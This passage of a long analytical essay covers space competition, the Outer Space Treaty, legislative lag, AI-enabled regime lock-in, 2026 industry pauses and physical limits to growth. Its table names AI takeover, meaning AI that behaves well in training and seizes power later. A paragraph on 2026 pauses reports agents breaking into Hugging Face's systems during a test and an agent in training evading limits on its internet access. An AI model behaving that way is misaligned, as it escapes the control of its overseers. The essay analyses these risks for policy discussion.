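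Parrack and Davidson discuss several ways an early lead could grow. The leader could take the best orbits, improve its designs through more attempts, and develop space robots sooner. It could also start using material from the Moon or asteroids instead of launching it from Earth. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* estimates that a rival who started a Dyson swarm four years after the leader would need about 80 times the original investment to catch up, so if the leader started with $500 million, the rival would need $40 billion.

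A lead of this kind lasts only if the follower grows no faster than the leader. With a doubling time of eight months, a one-year head start makes the leader about 2.8 times as large. If the follower copied the leader's designs and doubled every six months, it would catch up three years after starting. The essay also notes that anyone can build collectors closer to the Sun and shade those farther out. It treats this as a reason to expect a single winner, but the same tactic would also let a latecomer overtake the leader.

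A commenter named Tom argued that one country could pull decisively ahead without leaving Earth, because growth there has so many doublings left. The essay's author answered that a weaker country could still win by investing in space first, perhaps disguising the project as asteroid mining. Another commenter found secrecy implausible, because getting from today's technology to a self-copying factory in deep space would take a project larger than Apollo.

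The leader could also try to make its lead permanent by force, which Parrack and Davidson call "pulling up the ladder". Golden Dome, the missile defence system that the United States is planning, would include satellites that shoot down missiles soon after launch. Similar weapons could presumably hit a rival's space rockets, which are slower to prepare and easier to see than missiles. Parrack expects the United States to build the ability to threaten other countries' nuclear deterrents from space, but to refrain from using it.

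Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites, blinding them with lasers from the ground, or attacking launch sites. According to The Space Review, documents that journalists published in July 2026 describe a joint Russian and Chinese plan to jam, hack and physically destroy Starlink, SpaceX's communications network. In 2026, Iranian jamming at one point blocked more than 80% of Starlink's data, and SpaceX's countermeasures only partly restored service.

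Destroying satellites one at a time is a losing strategy at present, because an anti-satellite missile costs tens of millions of dollars and a Starlink satellite costs a few million. A country with few satellites of its own could instead fill an orbit with debris. A lead in launch capacity seems easier to lose than a lead in factories on the Moon, because launch capacity depends on a few launch sites and on orbits that a much weaker country could ruin.

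### What the Outer Space Treaty forbids

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major space powers have joined, bars countries from claiming sovereignty over the Moon, planets or asteroids by use, occupation or any other means. It bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and military bases and weapons tests on other worlds. Countries must authorise and supervise their companies' activities in space, pay for certain kinds of damage, and consult each other before doing anything likely to cause harmful interference.

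The treaty doesn't ban conventional weapons in orbit, so an interceptor satellite without a nuclear warhead is legal. It sets no limit on how many satellites one country may have, and an American regulator could approve a million without a vote by anyone else. It also doesn't settle who owns material a company extracts. A 2015 US law lets American companies keep and sell what they extract, and the Artemis Accords, signed by the United States and dozens of other countries, hold that extraction isn't in itself a claim to territory. *Space travel's new frontier*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that investors need full private ownership of land on other worlds and that the United States should renegotiate the treaty to get it.

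*3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes seizing power with a Dyson swarm as completely legal at present. That is probably right about placing collectors around the Sun, but it is much less clear that mining the material to build them would be legal. A country that dismantled Mercury would leave nothing for anyone else to use, which is hard to distinguish from appropriating the planet, and the Outer Space Treaty forbids appropriation. No court has ruled on such a case, and what countries do first may settle the question instead. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that competition over the first bases on the Moon or Mars could establish lasting uncooperative norms. Any country can also leave the treaty on a year's notice, so one with a large enough lead could comply until the rules constrained it and then withdraw.

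## Government and law during rapid change

The Outer Space Treaty came into force in October 1967, ten years after the first satellite and two years before anyone walked on the Moon. Laws have often taken much longer to follow new technologies.

Government can speed up or slow down the other changes in a sequence of revolutions. German subsidies helped make solar panels cheap, for example, while a governor's order stopped Texas data centres from connecting to the grid. The other changes can also transform government. In 1831 Manchester, the centre of the British cotton trade, had no member of Parliament of its own. The Reform Act of 1832 gave it two, and a year later the reformed Parliament passed the first factory law with paid inspectors.

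### How long the law has taken

Soon after Arkwright's mill opened at Cromford in 1771, mill owners were employing large numbers of children, many of them paupers whom parishes had sent away as apprentices. Parliament first acted in 1802, when it limited apprentices to twelve hours' work a day. It left enforcement to unpaid local visitors, who did little. The law also soon failed to cover most of the children, because steam power let owners build mills in towns and hire children who lived at home and weren't apprentices. An act of 1819 covered those children but created no inspectors.

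In 1833, 62 years after the mill at Cromford opened, Parliament paid for four inspectors to cover roughly 3,000 textile mills. The inspectors had trouble proving a child's age because civil registration of births in England began only in 1837.

Controls on nuclear weapons took less time, but the world was in more danger in the meantime. In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for an international authority to control all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto over punishments, and by the end of December the plan had failed. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain, France and China followed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, took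 effect in March 1970, nearly 25 years after Hiroshima. By then the world had about 38,000 warheads.

The length of these delays depends on where one starts and stops counting. The first factory law came after 31 years, and the US Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission within a year of Hiroshima. The main causes of delay were mill owners' opposition to the factory laws and distrust between the two strongest nuclear powers, so faster drafting would have helped very little in either case.

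### The same delays at ten times the speed

If technology advances k times as fast as it does now and a law takes L years to put in place, the world goes through k × L years' worth of technological change, at today's pace, before it has the law. If AI brings a century of progress in a decade, k is 10, and a 25-year delay covers 250 years' worth of change. To fall no further behind than they did in the past, governments would have to act ten times as fast. They would have to set up a factory inspectorate in about six years, agree a Non-Proliferation Treaty in two and a half, and complete the Baruch Plan talks in 20 days.

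The period of rapid change might be shorter than the delay in making laws. If it lasted ten years, a law that took 25 would come long after the decisions it was meant to govern.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last hundred years of history compressed into ten. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare the compression to technology keeping its usual pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

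AI could speed up government by drafting laws, checking compliance or finding terms that both sides of a negotiation would accept. But if technology advanced ten times as fast, cutting a 25-year delay by four-fifths would still leave five years, enough for 50 years' worth of technology. Some periods are also fixed by law, such as an American president's four-year term, which would cover 40 years' worth of change. In 2020 a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results were announced. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that this may be because the US drug regulator has to give 15 days' public notice of such meetings. A legislature could abolish that rule quickly, but only once someone had noticed it.

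### Which problems can wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if how we handle it will greatly affect the value of present and future life. People who expect AI to be the last revolution would leave most grand challenges for AI to solve. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. For example, there is little point in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it far better. They also expect nanotechnology, and ways of altering what people want, to come late enough that only a few specialists need to work on them now.

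By their test, a problem can't wait if it arrives before AI can help, or if the chance to deal with it ends before then. Early work is also worthwhile if it would get good AI advice to decision-makers sooner, or to more of them. The table applies the first two conditions.

| Challenge | Example | Reason to start early |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI behaves well in training and seizes power later | Arrives before AI that people can trust to help |
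| Destructive technologies | Engineered diseases, or enough insect-sized drones to kill everyone | May arrive before good defences |
| Concentrated power | A leader with a robot army no longer needs loyal soldiers | Arrives early, and the winner controls the later AI |
| Lock-in of values | A government builds its ideology into the AI that runs the state | Later opponents may have no way to undo it |
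| Digital minds | Companies make vast numbers of AI systems that might be conscious | Early laws and habits could last |
| Space | One country takes most of the resources | Early rules set precedents |
| Competitive pressure | Countries that skip safety work grow faster | Agreements get harder once one side is winning |
| Public reasoning | AI makes false claims very persuasive | Harm may come before the remedies |

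Their list also includes opportunities, such as enough wealth for everyone to live very well, and developments that nobody has thought of yet.

The best argument for acting early is that rivals may both have a selfish reason to share the gains only before one of them has won. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), China has a 20% chance, and the winner takes all the world's resources. Suppose also that each country values a share of those resources at the square root of that share, so that the first tenth is worth much more than the last. A guaranteed 80% share is then worth 0.89 to the United States, against 0.8 for the gamble. A guaranteed 20% share is worth 0.45 to China, against 0.2. Both should therefore prefer to agree in advance to split the gains. But once the United States has won, keeping everything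 is worth 1 to it and honoring the agreement only 0.89, so it no longer has a selfish reason to share.

The same numbers are a reason China might not trust the promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible would be very hard, though they hope AI could help verify them.

Their test also requires some idea of which problems will come first, and they concede that hardly anyone in 1925 could have foreseen most of the challenges of the following century. The factory law of 1802 came early, but it suited the industry as it had been rather than as it was becoming. These failures of foresight are a good reason to prefer measures that don't depend on a precise forecast. Their suggestions include letting civil servants use the best AI models and agreeing beforehand on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers.

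### Drafts that were ready before the shock

Most of the work of founding the United Nations was done before the San Francisco conference of 1945, according to van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter*. Leo Pasvolsky, an official at the US State Department, began planning in 1939. A subcommittee met 45 times over nine months and gave President Roosevelt a draft in March 1943. By the end of that year the draft included a small security council with a veto for the great powers, a general assembly and an international court. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China agreed on the outline in the autumn of 1944. The final stage was fast. Delegates met in San Francisco on 25 April 1945, fifty countries signed the Charter on 26 June, and it took effect in October.

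The war made governments willing to sign, and the planners had a plan ready. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* uses the same reasoning when it recommends working out the best design for a joint AI project in case political opinion suddenly changes. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most kinds of mental work about as well as people.) Another Forethought note proposes that when AI crosses agreed thresholds, the United States should pause its most advanced development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. The San Francisco conference took twice that long, even though it began with an agreed outline. The note also expresses doubt about whether enforcement would work.

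Preparation is not enough, however. Woodrow Wilson had about 150 scholars preparing for peace during the First World War, but the US Senate still kept the country out of the League of Nations. Roosevelt and Truman learned from this and gave leading Republicans important roles in negotiating the United Nations Charter. The State Department also ran a large publicity campaign. The Baruch Plan, which needed the agreement of the United States and the Soviet Union after they had become rivals, failed a year and a half after the Charter succeeded.

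The delegates signed the Charter 20 days before the first atomic test, and hardly any of them knew that the bomb existed. They designed the institution to prevent another war like the Second World War. Countries have amended the Charter only five times since, all between 1965 and 1973, to make room for new members. Some choices that now look permanent were nearly accidental. France has a veto largely because Churchill wanted another European power on the council, and the French had to be persuaded to accept the seat.

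van der Merwe and Hadshar based their note on 20 hours of research, and no specialist has reviewed it. One founding also can't show how often prepared drafts succeed. It does show that a design made in a hurry, or for a different problem, can still be in force eighty years later.

### How AI could make a regime permanent

No past ruler has made a regime permanent, partly because rulers need other people. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu lost power within days once the army changed sides. Rulers also die, and their successors want different things. Foreign rivals can also force a change. Japan's shoguns kept most foreigners out for over two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853.

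The argument for lock-in is that AI could remove each of these causes of change. A robot army and an automated civil service might carry out orders like Ceaușescu's, which human soldiers and officials could refuse. AI could watch everyone and pick out dissenters early. A ruler's values could outlive the ruler in AI systems, which can be copied exactly, whereas parents and teachers pass on beliefs imperfectly. Rivals would matter less if one country had outgrown all the others, or if countries had agreed to a world government. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that AI might enforce treaties so reliably that they stayed in force even after every party regretted signing.

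A locked-in regime could end the sequence of revolutions by banning any research that threatened it. It could also redirect the sequence, for example by putting most new wealth into weapons or space and little into what its subjects want. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people could seize power with AI of intermediate ability, short of superintelligence, and would then control the more capable systems that came later.

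Removing most of the causes of change would not be enough to make a regime permanent, though. If a regime has a constant chance h of falling each year, it has an even chance of lasting ln 2/h years. Suppose that each year it has a 2% chance of falling to a coup or revolt, a 1% chance of breaking up over the succession, and a 1% chance of losing a war. It then has an even chance of lasting about 17 years. If AI removed the first two risks completely, that would rise to 69 years. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, all the risks together would have to stay below 0.07% a year.

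AI would also add new risks for rulers. A ruler who replaces a million soldiers with one software system no longer has to worry that soldiers will refuse orders on moral grounds, but could lose control of the force to anyone who gets into the system. Technology would also keep changing. A regime that allowed research might lose control of some new invention, while stopping research would leave it behind any rival that continued.

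Copying values exactly may not preserve them in practice either, because somebody has to apply them to new situations. The UN Charter still requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members for major decisions, but the Security Council has long let a resolution pass when one of them abstains. A defender of the lock-in argument could answer that an AI system can preserve the original judge as well as the text. That is a fair reply if the system's judgement stays stable over centuries, which nobody has been able to test.

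Lock-in for a few decades seems much more plausible than permanent lock-in. A few decades could still be decisive, because if technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, a regime that lasted 20 years would govern as much change as two centuries would bring at today's rate.

### Whether anyone can choose the pace

Slowing technology down would also give governments more time. In the formula k × L, halving the pace (k) has the same effect as halving the time it takes to pass a law (L).

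In 2026, AI companies showed that they can pause training, at least briefly. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The companies set the terms of these pauses themselves and could end them at any time.

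Anthropic's safety policy used to commit it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but the company dropped that pledge in February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes commercial sense, because a company with a six-month lead can pause for six months without falling behind, while a company with no lead falls behind as soon as it pauses. Under the new policy, however, Anthropic is least likely to pause when the race is closest, which is when rivals are most tempted to cut corners.

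In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. Evaluators might find a reason to slow down, but the commitment doesn't oblige either company to do so.

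The White House accord of 29 September is similar. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a single page that six companies signed voluntarily. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to other systems, with checks by an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported at the time that the White House was considering whether to make the accord legally binding.

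The accord got its first deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will "aim" to meet by the January deadline. These are promises that the law does not enforce, and none of them limits how fast a company can develop AI. Outside auditors could still matter later, since any binding rule would need people who know how to check compliance.

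American politicians disagree about whether to go further. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. President Trump opposes any global regulation that would "control or stifle" it. (His administration now says "super intelligence", or SI, where most people say AI.)

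An agreement to slow down would probably have to include China. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. These measures could reduce misunderstandings without slowing AI development.

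According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments would still have to settle what counts as a major decision, and whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds has taken part in it.

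Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Those limits are legally binding and could slow Chinese AI considerably. But Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead, and nothing he has described would require either country to slow down.

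## What could bring the sequence to an end

The best-known claim that invention will end comes from I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

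This claim is about who does the inventing, since people could stop only because machines would carry on. Good (1959) had already written, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, that people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines.

Gizmodo points out that people who quote Good's sentence often leave out its condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. If the machine weren't docile, people might lose any say over which inventions came next, but the inventions could keep coming. Good's argument therefore gives no reason to expect technological revolutions to stop.

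Several things could end the sequence of technological revolutions. The world could run out of important things to discover, or new discoveries could become too expensive. Growth could reach physical limits. A catastrophe could destroy the economy, or people could decide to stop research. Discovery and growth could also end separately. A civilisation that had discovered everything could still spend millions of years spreading through the galaxy, and one that had stopped growing could still invent things.

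### Nothing important left to discover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" holds that unless research and development effectively cease, people (or their successors) will eventually obtain every important capability that any possible technology could provide. The world would then have reached technological maturity. The idea is plausible because somebody will have a reason to pursue any useful capability, and there is a lot of time to succeed. But the conjecture doesn't specify when this would happen, and it doesn't rule out research continuing forever with smaller and smaller gains.

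Particular technologies reach their limits. Large electric motors already turn more than 95% of the electricity they use into motion, so no future motor can do even 6% more work with the same power. Yet people kept finding new uses for motors long after the motors had little room to improve. Technological maturity would require every important field to reach its limits, along with every field nobody has thought of yet.

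It is hard for scientists to tell how close they are to running out of fundamental discoveries. In 1894, the year before Röntgen discovered X-rays, the physicist Albert Michelson said that most of the grand underlying principles of physics had probably been established.

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky notes that Isaac Asimov's history of discovery starts 4 million years ago but devotes 553 of its 654 pages to the years after 1500. He grants that such books may favour the recent past. The page count is a reason to doubt that discovery had already faded, but the same pattern would appear if the stock of discoveries were limited and people were rapidly using it up. Gordon thinks this is roughly what happened between 1870 and 1970.

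Faster research would bring technological maturity sooner, so people who expect revolutions to follow one another quickly have more reason to expect the sequence to end soon. If the remaining discoveries would take 1,000 years at today's pace, AI that made research ten times faster would complete them in 100.

### Discoveries that cost too much

The next discovery could become too expensive to be worth making long before there is nothing left to discover. Physicists would like to run experiments at the energies where quantum effects on gravity should become strong. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva is 27 km around. A collider with the same magnets would have to be about 2,500 light-years around to reach those energies. A cleverer design might be much smaller, but nobody has come up with one.

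The research equation from the section on automated research shows how progress could fade. Suppose that research effort stops growing, because the world can't add any more people or computers. Technology A, starting from a level of 1 and an initial growth rate g, then follows

A(t) = (1 + β·g·t)^(1/β)

If g is 1.5% a year and β is 2.4, the estimate for the whole economy, technology takes about 119 years to double. The next doubling takes about 630 years and the one after that about 3,300, because each takes 2^2.4, or about 5.3, times as long as the one before. After 1,000 years, technology would be 4.5 times as advanced as at the start, compared with about 3 million times if growth had continued at 1.5%.

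On these assumptions, progress never completely stops, but anyone alive a thousand years from now could reasonably think it had. How soon progress becomes that slow depends on how long research effort can keep growing, which depends partly on how much energy and matter researchers can use.

### Physical limits on energy use

The world uses about 633 exajoules of energy a year, according to Nachtrieb and Smith, which is a continuous 2 × 10¹³ watts. If energy use grows continuously at a rate r, it reaches M times its present level after

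t = ln(M)/r

years. The table applies this formula to four limits.

| Limit | Multiple of present use | Years at 3% | Years at 15% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat equals 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 60 | 137 | 27 | 14 |
| Energy use equals all the sunlight reaching the Earth | 8,700 | 302 | 60 | 30 |
| Waste heat brings the Earth's surface to 100°C | 11,000 | 310 | 62 | 31 |
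| Energy use equals the Sun's whole output | 19 trillion | 1,020 | 204 | 102 |

At a constant growth rate, the time needed to reach a limit rises only with the logarithm of that limit, so even large errors in the limits make little difference to the dates. A limit ten times as high would take only 77 more years to reach at 3% growth, and less than eight more at 30%.

Waste heat matters because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. In the first row, it would add about 2.4 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface. That is slightly less than the warming effect people had added by 2019, mostly through greenhouse gases. A world that ran entirely on fusion and emitted no carbon could therefore still have a serious climate problem.

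*Growth Has an Expiration Date*, by the physicist Tom Murphy in Scientific American, argues that if energy use kept growing at roughly its historical rate, waste heat would make water boil at the Earth's surface in a little over 400 years, whatever the energy technology.

Solar panels on the ground are an exception, since most of the sunlight they use would have warmed the Earth anyway. If the Earth absorbed all the sunlight that reached it, the same kind of calculation gives an average temperature of about 42°C, compared with 15°C today. That would be catastrophic, but solar power on the ground would run short of sunlight before it could boil the oceans. Industry in space could avoid both limits, as long as it didn't send too much of its energy back to Earth.

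Nachtrieb and Smith use the same formula and get similar results. For the Sun's whole output, their value of ln(M) is 30.6, and dividing that by 0.15 gives 204 years. Their table rounds the coefficient to 30 and gives 200 years. They calculate that growth would reach the limits on Earth in about 60 to 70 years. Their statement that growth of 15% a year would shorten this timescale from millennia to decades is therefore right for the limits on Earth, but not for the Sun's whole output.

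Even the 200-year estimate is too short, because it assumes that all the world's energy use starts growing by 15% a year immediately. Only data centres' energy use is growing that fast, and starting from the 485 TWh they used in 2025 adds about 39 years.

Nachtrieb and Smith also simulate a world that runs on fusion until about 2200, when it has burned all the deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in the oceans. With growth of 15% a year, the world would burn about a seventh of the original supply in the final year. That would produce heat more than 500,000 times as fast as the Earth absorbs energy from sunlight, and the Earth's surface would have to be hotter than the Sun's to radiate it away. Heat would therefore make this growth unsafe on Earth before the fuel ran out.

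### Boiling oceans 26 years after a superintelligence

Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, gives the shortest time limit. He supposes that a superintelligence raises world economic growth to 35% a year and that energy use grows almost as fast, starting from 18 trillion watts. Waste heat would then boil the oceans in about 26 years.

Naudé assumes that energy use grows 0.9 times as fast as output, or 31.5% a year, but he mistakenly divides by 35%, the growth rate of output. Dividing by 31.5% gives about 30 years until the oceans boil, a figure he also mentions. The 0.9 is itself doubtful, because he describes it as a correlation, which measures how closely two things move together rather than how much one rises when the other does. World energy use grew by about 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024, roughly two-thirds as fast as output. At that ratio, the oceans would boil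 after about 40 years.

Three of Naudé's other premises matter more: that growth of 35% a year continues for decades, that the economy stays on Earth, and that it gets its energy from something other than sunlight falling on the Earth. He writes that growth at today's rate would boil the oceans within about 400 years even if all energy were renewable, but this can't be true of solar panels on the ground. After 30 years of 35% growth, output would be about 36,000 times what it is now, and an economy that large could very probably move its power stations into space.

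Naudé anticipates the reply that computers will become more efficient. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a minimum known as Landauer's limit, so efficiency can't improve forever if computers keep erasing more bits. A computer that erased almost nothing could in principle use less energy, but nobody has built a practical one. Naudé is right that better efficiency would probably only delay the problem.

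On Naudé's figures, with the slip corrected, waste heat would reach 1% of absorbed sunlight after about 13 years. People would then have about 17 years to respond before the oceans boiled, and much less before many places became too hot to live in. Britain's first factory law took longer than that, so people might fail to respond in time. But the calculation is best read as a limit on how long fusion-powered growth of 35% a year could continue on Earth. It is weak evidence that a superintelligence would cause civilisation to collapse on that schedule.

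### Growth that can't outrun light

An economy that already used the Sun's whole output would need other stars to keep increasing its energy supply. If it expanded in every direction at a speed v, after t years it would have reached everything within a sphere of volume

(4/3)·π·(v·t)³

The matter and energy within reach would therefore grow at most with the cube of time, which means a growth rate of 3/t after t years. That is 3% a year after 100 years, 0.3% after 1,000 and 0.03% after 10,000. Travelling at half the speed reaches an eighth as many stars in the same time, but the growth rate is the same. In our galaxy the rate would eventually fall to about 2/t, because most of the stars lie in a disc only about 1,000 light-years thick.

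Steady percentage growth soon becomes impossible under this limit. An economy that fills a sphere of radius X and grows at a rate r must push its edge outwards at r·X/3. That equals the speed of light when X is 3/r light-years, which is 100 light-years at 3% annual growth and 20 at 15%. In Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, an economy growing by 15% a year would reach that radius about 33 years after it first used the whole output of the Sun. Expansion could continue for millions of years after that, but the percentage growth rate would keep falling.

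### Whether value needs matter

Karnofsky argues that even today's growth rate can't last another 10,000 years. An economy that grows by 2% a year is about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times as large after 8,200 years. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's whole world economy. He therefore expects growth to slow, speed up until it reaches its limits, or collapse.

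Some readers replied that people can create more value without using more matter. Karnofsky answers with a thought experiment in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. Suppose the best second of someone's life were worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that there were one person for every atom in the galaxy, each living a year in which every second was that good. Annual growth of 2% would produce that much value in about 9,150 years. (Karnofsky puts ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this moves the date by only a little over a century.) If growth continued for another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to become about 20 billion times better.

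Karnofsky admits that this doesn't prove such growth impossible, but he asks why anyone should expect a trend a few centuries old to continue for another hundred centuries. His argument is persuasive if more value requires more of the things people already enjoy, but weaker if value depends on how people arrange matter, because atoms can form vastly more arrangements than there are atoms.

In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, Horii (2023) shows that official figures can keep showing steady percentage growth even if the quantity, quality and variety of products never grow exponentially. For this to happen, the economy has to introduce a constant number of new products a year, each product must get cheaper relative to newer ones as it ages, and people must eventually spend little on the old ones.

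Suppose that every year people buy one each of twenty products. Each year a new product arrives at a price of 100 and replaces the oldest, whose price has fallen to 50 over twenty years. These prices are relative to income, which stays at about 1,500. Statisticians compare purchases in neighbouring years at the same prices, so they record a gain of 100 from the new product and a loss of 50 from the old one. Measured growth is 50/1,500, or 3.3% a year. After 700 years, official output would be about ten billion times as large, though people would still be buying twenty products a year.

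In general, if p is a product's price and x is the quantity people buy at age τ, the growth rate is

g = −∫x·dp / ∫p·x·dτ

The fraction is the product's total price fall, weighted by quantity, divided by what people spend on it over its lifetime. In an extension of the model, basic goods such as grain can keep a fixed share of spending without stopping growth.

This answers part of Karnofsky's argument, because measured output needn't correspond to any physical quantity. But Karnofsky means growth in whatever makes output valuable. In the April 2024 version of the model, well-being rises by a constant amount each year, so its percentage growth falls towards zero. In an October 2025 revision, Horii finds that measured growth is closely related to growth in "money-metric utility", which is roughly the income people would need, at fixed prices, to be as well off. The numbers could become enormous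 without being meaningless, because new technology can provide goods that no earlier income could buy, such as antibiotics, which were unavailable at any price in 1700.

Growth in Horii's model still requires new products forever. It needs only a constant number each year, so 10,000 years of growth would take 10,000 times as many new products as one year. But if discovery ended or became too expensive, growth would end too. In the model, advertising can also raise measured growth by attracting people to new products that are no better than the old ones. The model therefore gives good reason to doubt that limits on energy and matter must end economic growth, but it is a poor guide to how much better life would get.

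### Collapse, or a decision to stop

A catastrophe could end the sequence much sooner than any physical limit would. Naudé cites Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe within a century, with AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war among the largest risks. He also compares economic growth since 1700 to a tumour that grows until it kills its host. The comparison is limited because people, unlike a tumour, can notice what they are doing and change course.

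Naudé also tries to estimate how long humanity has left from our place in the order of human births. About 117 billion people have been born so far. If we are equally likely to be anywhere in the full list of people who will ever live, there is an even chance that no more than another 117 billion will follow. At 134 million births a year, that many births would take about 870 years. If world population instead shrinks to 2.9 billion by 2200 and stays there, they would take about 3,500 years.

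Naudé applies similar reasoning to industrial civilisation, which he dates from 1700, and gets a 95% chance that it will last between 8 and about 13,000 more years. The answer depends largely on the starting point. The astrophysicist Richard Gott, who developed this method, started with the origin of our species and got an upper limit of 7.8 million years. These calculations use no information about actual dangers, and their ranges are too wide to be strong evidence against any forecast of the next few centuries.

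Naudé points out that if nuclear war has a constant chance p of happening each year, the chance of avoiding it for T years is (1 − p)^T, which approaches zero as T grows. If the risk keeps falling, the chance of avoiding war need not approach zero. For example, if the risk is 10% this century and halves every century after that, the chance of avoiding nuclear war forever is about 81%.

A collapse might not be permanent. Survivors could have books and plenty of scrap metal, but they would have to dig deeper for coal than the first industrial societies did. Naudé thinks civilisation could get stuck in repeated collapses, always too poor to leave the planet. There has never been a worldwide industrial collapse, so there is little evidence about how often people would recover.

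People could also choose to stop, which is the exception that Bostrom's conjecture allows. Governments have sometimes abandoned a technology they could have kept. Between 1405 and 1433 China's Ming dynasty sent huge fleets as far as East Africa, then ended the voyages. Ocean exploration continued without China, and Portuguese ships reached the Indian Ocean later that century.

Stopping research everywhere would be much harder. If each of twenty countries had an independent 1% chance a year of resuming it, the chance that none did so for a century would be about two in a billion. A single world government with the same 1% chance would go the century without resuming it about 37% of the time. A lasting stop would therefore probably require something close to global lock-in.

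## Which change would come first

Unless a catastrophe or a worldwide ban ends the sequence of changes, their order depends on what each one requires. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that this order deserves at least as much attention as the date of AGI, because early changes affect who has power and what tools they have when later changes arrive.

### What each change needs

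| Change | What it needs first | What it could speed up |
|---|---|---|
| AI does most AI research | Computing power, electricity, room for experiments | Nearly everything below |
| AI does most office work | Reliable models, new routines in firms | Investment in computers and robots |
| Science in general speeds up | AI researchers, laboratories, later robots | Robots, energy, medicine |
| Factories build factories | AI that can control robots, precision parts | Chips, power stations, laboratories |
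| Energy supply grows much faster | Equipment, permits, grid connections | Computing, then AI research |
| Industry expands in space | Cheap launch, robots that need no crew | Energy and computing |
| AI changes how people learn and decide | Models not much better than today's, and trust | Government, and agreements between countries |

Only two of these links come close to being strict requirements. Factories that build factories and heavy industry in space both need capable robots first. In the other links, the earlier change may help the later one but isn't required. AI might help energy companies build faster, for example, but Chinese firms built their enormous solar factories without waiting for it.

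Office automation, AI research and growth in the power supply are all under way at the same time. Some of these changes can also reinforce each other. More electricity lets companies run more computers, which can do more AI research, and better AI may help engineers build more power stations. Davidson and colleagues add that new chips make new software improvements possible, so software progress could pick up again after fading.

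Because the changes overlap, putting them in order requires a rule for when each has arrived. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, the footnoted version of the same essay, suggests picking a key threshold for each change. The choice of thresholds can reverse the order. For instance, companies already make humanoid robots, but few forecasters expect robots to build most new factories before AI does most AI research.

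### AI research or ordinary work

Forethought's papers usually describe this order: AI first takes over AI research, then other technology speeds up, factories start to build factories, and industry eventually expands into space. The premise is that AI will become capable of AI research well before it is capable of most other jobs.

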